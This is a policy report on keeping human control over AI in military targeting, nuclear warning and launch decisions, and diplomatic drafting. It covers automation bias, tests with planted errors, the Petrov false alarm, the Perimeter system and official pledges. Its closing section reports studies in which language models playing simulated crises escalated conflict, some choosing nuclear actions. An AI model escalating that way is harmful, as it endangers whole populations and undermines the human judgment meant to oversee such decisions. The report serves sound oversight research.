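A score of 87 per cent is informative only if about 87 per cent of recommendations with that score turn out to be right in conditions like the current ones. An army can learn whether this is true only from its own test data. Without such data, leaving the number off the screen would be safer.

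*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests showing a range instead of a single figure. If the limit for civilian deaths is 20, an estimate of 14 looks acceptable, but an officer who sees "between 5 and 30" knows that the strike could exceed the limit. The range is meant to make her think harder about a case that would look simple with a single figure.

### Giving explanations

Requirements for military AI often ask for explanations, but some experiments have found no significant benefit from them. In *Engaging with AI*, neither written nor visual explanations significantly changed how well people's reliance on the AI matched its accuracy. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI to predict incomes and criminal reoffending. Analyses written by a language model did not significantly change the accuracy of people's decisions or their reliance on the AI, whether they saw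 the analyses together or one after another.

Explanations can also do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with explanations, but the accuracy of people's decisions did not meaningfully change. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, and people who saw only the prediction were better at telling good ones from bad. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a similar result, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at recognising the correct ones.

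Expertise may not help much against a plausible argument. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about teaching. When the AI supplied only a wrong label, the tutors' decisions were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the lay people's 75.5 per cent. When written reasoning was the only explanation, the groups did not differ significantly. The tutors may have kept a small advantage that the experiment could not detect, but the result does not support the idea that experts see through bad reasoning.

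This evidence all comes from civilian tasks, and the explanations were mostly fluent text, which can be just as persuasive when the answer is wrong. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites work in which explanations did help, by showing where the person's reasoning differed from the model's. On a targeting screen, an analyst can check "his phone was at the depot on 3 and 9 June" but not "behaviour consistent with a militant". A drafter who wants explanations should ask for checkable facts and any evidence that contradicts the recommendation, and should count the reading time as part of the review. The full technical explanation is still worth saving for investigators.

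### Holding reviewers accountable

Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In the experiment closest to military work, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among those held accountable.

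Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in flight simulations had no significant effect on their performance. Feeling accountable seemed to matter more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. For the pilots, this link came from an analysis done after the experiment, so it may only mean that careful pilots also feel accountable.

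Signing a form is unlikely to make a careless reviewer careful, but what her superiors hold her accountable for probably matters. If they investigate only bad outcomes, she is safest agreeing with the machine, because she can say that the system recommended it. If they ask which sources she opened and what she concluded from them, agreeing doesn't protect her. Such questions take up officers' time and can frighten reviewers into refusing good targets.

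### Training on machine failures

People learn more from experiencing a failure than from being told that failures are possible. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students operate a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid warned them of faults and diagnosed the causes. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss two faults during training.

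The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of the students who had only been told about failures also missed it, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. The second time, the figures were 22 and 18 per cent, so the first group seems to have learned from one failure what it had not learned from the warning.

Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. Seeing the aid miss faults had not taught students to doubt its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, false diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them more watchful when the aid was silent. The samples were small, but the results suggest that crews in a targeting cell need to practise with every kind of failure, including an unflagged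 bus and a clinic labelled as a barracks.

A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it, so a record that a reviewer opened the photograph does not prove that she took in what it showed.

Telling people to verify a computer's instructions achieves less. In the second experiment reported by Skitka, neither putting the word "Verify" next to each instruction nor telling people that they must verify changed how many wrong instructions they obeyed. Only teaching them about omission and commission errors helped, and only partly. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, states that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is consistent with this partial improvement if "prevent" means "eliminate".

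Both experiments used students, and Skitka's simulated aviation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, drawing on the different cockpit designs of Airbus and Boeing, notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Training therefore can't replace a better interface. It also takes exercise time, and a crew that has seen many failures may start rejecting good recommendations.

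### Using a second reviewer

How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independently they check the work. If each of two people catches 60 per cent of the errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent. If the second person trusts the first instead of checking, the two together still catch only 60 per cent.

Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. It affected Skitka's two-person crews, in which the pilot and co-pilot looked at the same display. A second reviewer would be more likely to catch an error if he worked from a different source and gave his answer before learning the first reviewer's. Even then, a blurred image or a false intelligence report can fool both reviewers, so 84 per cent is optimistic.

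The second reviewer also adds wrong refusals. If each reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the correct recommendations and either can block a strike, the pair rejects almost 10 per cent. Using two reviewers also halves the number of recommendations the cell can review in a shift, from 144 to 72. A second reviewer may be worthwhile for attacks on people and houses, but hard to justify for an attack on a tank in the desert.

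### Testing with inserted errors

The remedies can look good in a procedure and still fail in the operations room, so testers can insert recommendations they know are wrong into an exercise and count how many the reviewers accept. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a version of this method for checking AI in scientific work. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces one known error. In a military exercise, she might take a clinic whose identity is certain and change only its label to "barracks". If the reviewer approves the strike, the tester knows which error he missed.

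She mixes these cases with correct recommendations and counts how many wrong ones the reviewers accept and how many correct ones they refuse. To test for omission errors, she removes the software's box from around a vehicle that is really there and checks whether anyone reports the vehicle.

Suppose reviewers see 60 wrong recommendations and accept none. It would be a mistake to conclude that they never miss any. If their true miss rate (the errors left over after the catch rate) were 5 per cent, the chance of catching all 60 would be:

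0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 per cent

If reviewers catch all 60 inserted errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on their miss rate is 4.9 per cent. At that miss rate, they would have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of inserted errors gives nearly the same bound, so getting it below 1 per cent takes about 300 errors. If the reviewers miss 6 of the 60, the observed miss rate is 10 per cent and the upper bound is about 19 per cent.

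These bounds assume that the errors are independent and resemble those the software will make. Testing reviewers with sixty mislabelled clinics doesn't show whether they would catch out-of-date addresses. If ten reviewers see six errors each, the total can look good even if one of them approves nearly everything.

**Realistic workload.** A test that mixes 60 errors with 60 correct recommendations could be finished in a day, but it would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when half do, and that they clear the empty images faster. At a 2 per cent error rate, a test with 60 errors needs 3,000 recommendations, or six shifts of 500.

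The shifts should also include the radio calls, interruptions and deadlines of a normal night, since these draw attention away from the software. An officer's performance when she is rested and has only one screen to watch is a poor predictor of her performance in the eleventh hour of a shift. Including these conditions makes the test expensive, and the Pentagon's testing rules don't mandate such a count, so somebody has to write it into the requirement.

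**Reviewers who expect a test.** Airports have tested screeners during live work for years. Software inserts stored images of guns and bombs into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before resuming work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport.

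That figure may be too high. When 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, 34 per cent looked unrealistic. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. If screeners had caught all of those because they looked fake, they would have caught only 82 per cent of the rest. Realistic images are achievable, though, since the problem affected 65 per cent of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8 per cent of those with bags.

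Reviewers who know they are being tested can read more slowly, refuse anything doubtful and look for signs of the tester's work. *Known Good, Known Bad* therefore compares neutral conditions with an announced audit. A targeting cell could do the same by announcing tests on some exercise shifts but not others. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors on announced shifts and 60 per cent on the others, 60 per cent is the better estimate for ordinary work. It is fair to tell crews that unannounced tests will happen at some point in the year.

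If the tests never stop, as at airports, operators will come to expect them as part of the job, and the extra care may last. But unlike an imaginary bomb in a bag, an imaginary barracks could lead to real harm if an operator approved a strike on it. Outside exercises, the software would have to ensure that a planted target can never reach a launcher. Testers should also repeat the exercise after a major software update, because the new version will make different mistakes.

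### Warning signs

Between tests, the logs can help testers decide where to look. Every sign in the table has a possible innocent explanation, so each is only a reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers agree with the software almost every time | The software is very accurate, or analysts removed the bad recommendations earlier | Insert known errors and count how many they accept |
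| Reviews last a few seconds | Analysts studied the file for days, and the reviewer only confirms that nothing has changed | Look for the earlier work and the names of those who did it |
| Nobody has recorded a refusal | Reviewers send doubtful cases back for more intelligence, and the system logs them as pending | Count the returned cases and ask what became of them |
| The written reasons are identical | The targets are alike, or the form offers a fixed menu | Ask the reviewer to point to the evidence in a few cases |
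| Reviewers seldom open the independent source | The same image already appears on the main screen | Watch a shift |
| The second reviewer never disagrees with the first | Both are right, or the first has already rejected the bad cases | Hide the first answer for a week and compare |
| Reviews get faster towards the end of a shift | The cell leaves its simplest cases until last | Shuffle the order of the cases |
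| Reviewers catch every error in announced tests | They are good at the job | Repeat the test without warning |

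## Human control over nuclear weapons

A targeting cell can practise catching hundreds of planted errors, but a president may never receive a real missile warning and would have only minutes to judge one. The decision therefore depends heavily on the warning and advice the president receives, and some of the best-known commitments on AI and nuclear weapons do not cover either.

### From the sensor to the launch order

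In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a rocket's engines within about a minute of launch. Ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later, once it has risen above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre in Colorado compare the satellite and radar data and judge how likely it is that North America is under attack. If the threat looks serious, the military connects the president to a conference of commanders and advisers, who describe the attack and the options they have prepared. The president alone decides whether to launch, and proves his or her identity with a code. If the president orders a launch, the Pentagon sends a short coded order, and crews in missile bunkers and submarines authenticate it and launch.

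Software already does much of the first step. It distinguishes a rocket's heat from forest fires and reflected sunlight, and calculates where the missile will land. Newer AI could be used in later steps, to merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment, estimate what the attacker intends, or rank the possible responses. How much of this has happened is not public. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret "vast data streams", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). This could refer to anything from missile warning to maintenance scheduling.

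Automation could give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and assessing the warning, assembling the conference and carrying out an order take 5 minutes each, the president has 15 minutes left. If a submarine fires from closer in and its missile takes 15 minutes, the president has none. Software that saved two minutes at each step would then give the president six. The Arms Control Association expects the opposite effect, because a faster tempo may leave people less able to oversee the decisions and the plans behind them. Both are possible, depending on whether the leader gets the minutes saved or the military uses them to launch sooner.

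These deadlines apply only if the leader wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. A country with submarines hidden at sea can still retaliate after an attack, so its leader can wait.

### Why the launch decision is too narrow

Suppose a program classifies a space launch as an attack, reports 98 per cent confidence, and offers the president three options, all of them nuclear strikes. If the president picks one, the government has kept a promise that a human will decide on nuclear use, even though software supplied both the false belief and the options.

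Nuclear false alarms have happened without AI. In January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising off Norway with instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The warning went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase he would have used to authorise a strike. The radar had worked properly, and the mistake was about the rocket's purpose.

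Automation bias could make an error like this harder to correct if the leader sees only a finished assessment. A leader who notices that a warning is weak may still not notice that the advice leaves out the option of waiting. Language models have also recommended escalation in some simulated crises.

Requirements for human control over nuclear decisions should begin with the sensor data. They could specify that people assess satellite and radar data separately before software merges them, that the leader hear what evidence would contradict the warning, and that every list of options include waiting.

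### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and his display indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

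The satellites followed elongated orbits from which they observed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth. The designers had chosen this view so that a rocket's exhaust would stand out against black space. That night the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that sunlight reflected off high clouds into the sensor, and the software classified the glare as rocket exhaust. The Soviet military later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit.

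Petrov knew none of this. According to *The Dead Hand* (2009) by David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed him, Petrov doubted the warning for several reasons. He had learned to expect a massive American first strike, and starting a nuclear war with five missiles made no sense. The system was new and he knew it had faults. Staff watching the satellite's visual picture could not see a launch, though the light was poor. Ground radars could not have helped him in the first minutes, because missiles from America would still have been below their horizon. He later estimated that there had been about a 50% chance the attack was real.

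He was right to give so much weight to what he knew before the alarm. Suppose that on an ordinary night the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false satellite alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the sensors never miss a real attack. False alarms are then a hundred times as common as attacks:

0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1 per cent

An alarm on such a night means about a 1 per cent chance that missiles are coming. In a crisis that raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm means about a 50 per cent chance. Conditions at the time of the September 1983 alarm were closer to a crisis, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

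An alarm is much stronger evidence of an attack when a second sensor confirms it. If radar has the same false-alarm rate as the satellite, and their faults are unrelated, an alarm from both on an ordinary night means about a 91 per cent chance of attack. But if one program merges the two sources before anyone sees them, a single mistake in that program can look like two confirmations.

Petrov may have saved the world, as people often say, but he had no authority to launch anything. His role was one step in assessing a warning, and the officers and politicians above him could also have doubted it. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that a decision to retaliate would have needed confirmation from several systems, but the Russian government had an interest in appearing careful. Nobody can say what the Soviet leadership would have done with a confirmed warning and ten minutes left.

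The Petrov case shows that a warning system can report a nonexistent attack with high confidence, and that a person can recognise the error using knowledge the system was not built to consider. It does not show that people usually will, since one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 95 per cent. In 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning displays, and in 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents produced false reports of changing numbers of incoming missiles. If those two incidents, Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket count as four successes in four attempts, the upper bound falls only to 53 per cent. Even that bound is optimistic, because the four cases are not a random sample. If someone had failed to recognise a false alarm, the resulting nuclear war might have left nobody to record it.

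Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than five missiles could also have been wrong. An enemy who wanted to destroy only the Soviet command system might have fired five. A programmer could write his rule into the software, and an attacker who learned of it would know how many missiles to send. Petrov was useful as a check because he understood the equipment and felt free to disbelieve its warning, but requiring a human operator does not guarantee either quality. He thought some of his colleagues, who were career soldiers and not engineers like him, would have passed the warning on.

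### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter in case its leaders died before they could give an order. Journalists often call it the "dead hand". Its rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. Once launched, they fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to any surviving missiles.

The existence of Perimeter, a Soviet system that used command rockets to trigger missile launches, is well established. Designers and officers who worked on it have described it. The Soviet military tested it in November 1984, when a command rocket triggered the launch of a real missile, and put it on duty in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that the system still existed and was on alert. Command rockets do not in themselves replace a human decision. The United States kept similar rockets until 1991 to pass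 on orders if an attack had destroyed its other communications.

There is less evidence about who launches the command rockets. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, said three conditions had to be met before a small crew in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch: the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the links to the General Staff were dead. On this account, Perimeter has a human in the loop. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it.

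Other former officials gave American interviewers conflicting accounts in the early 1990s, and at least one described a system that sensors could trigger by themselves. Yarynich's account is more detailed and more consistent with Hoffman's other sources, but it relies on the memories of a few people and describes the system as it was in the 1980s. Russia has not published how Perimeter works today, and no public evidence supports claims that it now uses AI.

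Even on Yarynich's account, in which humans make the decision, a few officers cut off from everyone would have to decide whether to help destroy another country, based on seismic and radiation readings and the silence of their superiors. They could not find out whether the war had already ended.

### What governments have promised

The wording of the commitments matters more than usual, because there is no treaty to interpret them and no court to appeal to.

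| Commitment | Central wording | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning and advice too, if "informing" includes them | Policy, which a president can replace |
| Joint paper by Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action | The same | Political promise |
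| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | Political promise |
| US defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Carrying out an order, and checking that it is genuine | Policy in a statute, with no penalty |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "Human control and oversight is maintained" over command, control and communications | The systems as a whole | Recommendation |
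| Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 | No AI or autonomy in a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The decision | None unless enacted |

The two texts from 2022 go furthest in covering warning and advice because they use the word "informing". Britain, France and the United States presented their joint paper to that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this 1968 agreement, five states may keep nuclear weapons for now and the other parties may not acquire them. Britain had separately promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI.

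It is unclear what human "involvement" in informing a decision requires. Software already classifies which flashes of heat are rockets, and no person could review every flash. The promise of human involvement presumably means that someone examines the results before they reach the leader, but a person who approved every warning in five seconds would still satisfy it.

The statement Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Peru in November 2024 was much narrower. It was significant mainly because China had not made this commitment jointly with the United States before. It does not cover warning, and it might allow automatic retaliation. A leader who switched on such a system during a crisis could claim to have made the decision then, much as a commander can claim to have exercised judgment by launching a munition that selects its own target.

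Of these promises, only the one in the American defence act for 2025 is already law in a nuclear-armed state. Congress would have to amend the act to withdraw the policy, which is harder than issuing a new strategy. But the act only declares what AI "should not" compromise. It creates no offence and requires no inspections. It protects the steps after the president has decided, so it would not prevent faulty software from misleading the president beforehand.

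In 2025 the General Assembly took note of American, Chinese, French and British promises about AI, but it had no equivalent Russian promise to cite. Russian doctrine does reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. As revised in November 2024, it also lists reliable data about a ballistic missile attack as grounds for using them, so the quality of the warning is central to his decision.

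In October 2026 India told the UN that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, by contrast, provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatically" may mean only that officers would follow a prepared plan, but outsiders cannot tell.

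### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. Including systems without AI is sensible, since neither Petrov's warning satellites nor the Perimeter system of the 1980s needed it. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to explain how they put those policies into practice.

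The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained, which means China abstained.

Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own promise approvingly. One likely reason is that it covers whole systems, not just the launch decision, and calls on governments to report on them. It also repeatedly ties the subject to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which none of the four accepts as a near-term goal. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government plans to automate its arsenal, but it does suggest that these governments want to decide for themselves what their promises mean.

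At the same session, the United States objected to "a global governance regime" for AI. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* places this objection in the debate on a separate resolution about military AI in general. The objection is consistent with the US vote on the nuclear resolution but does not explain it.

Talks in 2026 increased support for human control over nuclear weapons but created no new obligations. At a UN exchange in Geneva in June, many participants insisted that people must make decisions about nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a chance for the five recognised nuclear powers to accept common wording on the issue. It ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke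 Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports, so it produced no agreed text on AI or any other subject. The 2015 and 2022 reviews had also failed.

The broadest wording came from states with no nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, including over command, communications and early-warning systems. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the treaty has 75 parties. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting.

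### The nuclear clause in the Senate's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would turn one part of the American promise into a prohibition. Arms Control Today traces the idea to a bipartisan proposal from 2023. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets in a separate bill, but the committee did not adopt it. Under the committee's text, software could therefore select the cities or bases in a nuclear plan as long as it did not decide to carry out the plan.

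Military planners prepare those options long before a crisis, and a president with ten minutes will choose among them rather than write new ones. Because the clause leaves out targeting, it would not affect much of what the president is choosing between. However, planners have months to check software's work on a target list, so a complete ban might remove a useful tool that they have time to use safely. Requiring people to review each target and record why it is on the list would address the same risk.

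The clause would still be stronger than the 2025 policy, because it forbids something instead of stating a principle. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in the summer of 2026.

### The case for automated retaliation

In their 2019 essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could soon leave a president too little time to receive a warning, decide and send an order. An enemy might be tempted to launch a surprise attack if it believed the attack would kill the president and silence the command system. Lowther and McGiffin argued that a system that detected the attack and carried out responses the president had chosen beforehand would remove that temptation.

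Yarynich made a subtler argument for Perimeter. A leader who fears dying before he can retaliate has a reason to launch on the first warning. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait and see whether the warning is real. Automating the later steps of a launch might therefore protect human judgment about whether to order one.

That works best for a system that waits for actual nuclear explosions, as Perimeter reportedly did, and hardly at all for one that acts on a warning of incoming missiles. Lowther and McGiffin wanted speed, so their system would have to act on warnings, and false warnings occurred in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured military AI, said nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated.

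Submarines already deal with much of the problem the two scholars describe, because an attack on Washington would not destroy missiles hidden in the Atlantic, and a successor to the president could order their launch later. In Britain, each prime minister writes a letter to the submarine commanders in case nobody is left to give the order. The commanders keep it in a safe and open it only if they conclude that the government no longer exists. The prime minister's decision is made in advance, but the commanders still have to judge whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met.

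An automated system would also have to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. If its chance of firing by mistake were 1 in 1,000 each year, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years. Showing from experience, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was no higher than this would take about 3,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. Engineers can simulate many more years, but only with the kinds of false alarm they have thought of, and they had not thought of the sunlight glare that caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983.

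An automatic system deters only those who know about it and believe it works. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, which suggests that it was meant more to reassure Soviet commanders than to deter the United States. But a government that publicises such a system to deter its enemies also gives them a reason to study what would trigger it and what would disable it.

### Checking a promise

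Inspectors can count missile silos, and satellites can photograph them. But as with the Altius drone, the hardware does not show whether a person has to approve a launch. That may depend on code and written orders, which a government can change after the inspectors leave. No nuclear power would let a rival examine the code, because the rival might learn how to block a launch or fake an order.

Even the verification of missile numbers has been breaking down. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, years after its inspections stopped.

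Governments have their own reason to keep such a promise, since few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. The pledge about the launch decision therefore requires them to give up little, and it is probably true in most cases. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how they are using AI for warning and advice, where AI offers real advantages and a pledge would require them to give up more.

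Some partial checks don't require revealing code. A government could publish what its forces do when an order fails to arrive and confirm that they never treat silence as authorisation to launch. It could tell its rivals about false alarms and their causes, as airlines do with near misses. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and each can compare the notices with its own satellite data. Similar notices about changes to warning software would be much harder to check, but would at least give the other side specific statements to question.

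## Human decisions in diplomacy and crises

A government can commit itself in one sentence of a letter, without a launch code or coded order. The software that helps write the letter only summarises, drafts, predicts and recommends, and its output reaches the minister as part of an ordinary briefing. The minister may never separately approve or reject what the software contributed.

### What the software does

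Embassies report to their ministry in formal messages called cables. A language model can condense a day's cables into a page and draft the replies. It can also suggest terms for an agreement, rank a minister's options, or play a rival government so that officials can try out a proposal. Some of this work is much easier to check than the rest.

| Task | A mistake that matters | What a reviewer can compare it with |
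|---|---|---|
| Summarising cables | The summary leaves out a hint that the other side would accept less | The cables |
| Drafting a message | "We will" replaces "we are prepared to consider" | The minister's instructions and earlier messages |
| Modelling an opponent | The forecast is that a rival will back down, and it doesn't | The rival's past behaviour, and the views of people who know its leaders |
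| Proposing terms | The terms include something parliament would reject | Legal advice, and the departments that would have to carry out the terms |
| Ranking options | The ranking gives no weight to a public humiliation | Other people's judgement of what matters |

The lower rows are harder to check because foreign policy has few right answers. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that governments have an almost unlimited range of moves, hide what they want, and pursue several goals at once, such as security, trade and their own political survival. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a minister had chosen differently. Pozniak and Sania suggest dividing the work into small tasks that testers can evaluate separately, and having people combine the results. This suits summaries and drafts but helps less with rankings, because whoever combines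 the pieces still has to decide how much a humiliation matters compared with a lost cargo.

### Documented uses

The US State Department has set up a hub to encourage employees to experiment with AI in diplomatic work, according to *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025). Such experiments could range from translating a press release to drafting a negotiating position, tasks that need very different amounts of review.

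Pozniak and Sania note that diplomacy is sensitive and that suppliers don't want to publicise their failures, so the uses of AI with the most serious consequences are the hardest for outsiders to see. They screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, published between 2018 and April 2026, and identified 12 relevant papers. The search will have missed some, and ministries may run secret tests, but anyone outside government has little evidence.

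Military planning overlaps with crisis diplomacy, and more about it is public because the Pentagon buys its software under contract. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists several American contracts, including one from March 2025 for a project called Thunderforge. Under that contract, a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft is developing software that drafts operational plans and orders and simulates the outcomes of different courses of action. The first users are to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Drinkall describes human-in-the-loop oversight as built in, which presumably means that an officer must accept a plan before anyone carries it out. That description leaves open whether the officer must also read the intelligence behind the plan or consider a course of action that the software did not propose.

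A foreign ministry could write a specific rule for each task. For example, an official might have to check each summary against a sample of the cables, a lawyer might have to review every sentence that makes a commitment, and officials might have to write at least one option of their own before seeing the software's.

### Who can bind a state

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit a country to a treaty without showing proof of authority. Other negotiators normally need "full powers", a document naming the person who may represent the state. Many treaties also need ratification, often after a vote in parliament. Software cannot hold full powers, so the law already requires a human to take the last step in committing a state to a treaty.

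Less formal statements and records can also bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that his government would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1933 that this spoken reply bound Norway. In 1994 its successor, the International Court of Justice, ruled that the minutes of a meeting were an international agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, even though Bahrain's foreign minister, who had signed them, said he had never meant to enter into a binding agreement. A model that drafts routine minutes or a reply may therefore be drafting a legal commitment, and a minister who skims the text may not be able to disown it later.

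Blaming the software would probably not help either. The Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw its consent because of a factual error that was essential to that consent, but not if the state's own conduct contributed to the error. The other side would argue that the state contributed by relying on a faulty summary. The treaty would probably also survive if the ministry had broken its own rules on reviewing AI drafts, because the convention makes an exception only for manifest violations of fundamentally important rules about who may conclude treaties. Reviewers therefore have to catch errors before the minister signs.

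A minister's signature shows that an authorised person consented, but not who chose the terms. Ministers have always signed texts that other people wrote, and human advisers also steer their decisions. Henry Kissinger joked that officials would offer a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. But a minister can ask an official why he left something out, and officials from different departments often disagree. If all the departments use the same model, their papers may agree because they contain the same mistake. Pozniak and Sania warn that shared suppliers could cause such failures across ministries and even allied governments.

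### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested which actions language models choose in fictional crises. The models in the earlier studies are obsolete, so those models' scores are only of historical interest, but later researchers have studied many of the same questions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The 27 possible actions ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models ten times each in three scenarios, and no model significantly reduced tension over the two weeks in any of them. In a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear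 actions in any scenario. A nuclear action added 60 points to the score and a peaceful one subtracted 2, so it took 30 peaceful actions to offset one nuclear action. The researchers also gave some countries conflicting aims, and acknowledged that they had not tested the models enough without such aims.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would have done the same. In the study, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts played out a fictional confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

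All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more warlike. But they responded oddly to their briefing. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so a minister could not have used these models to find out how a particular rival might behave.

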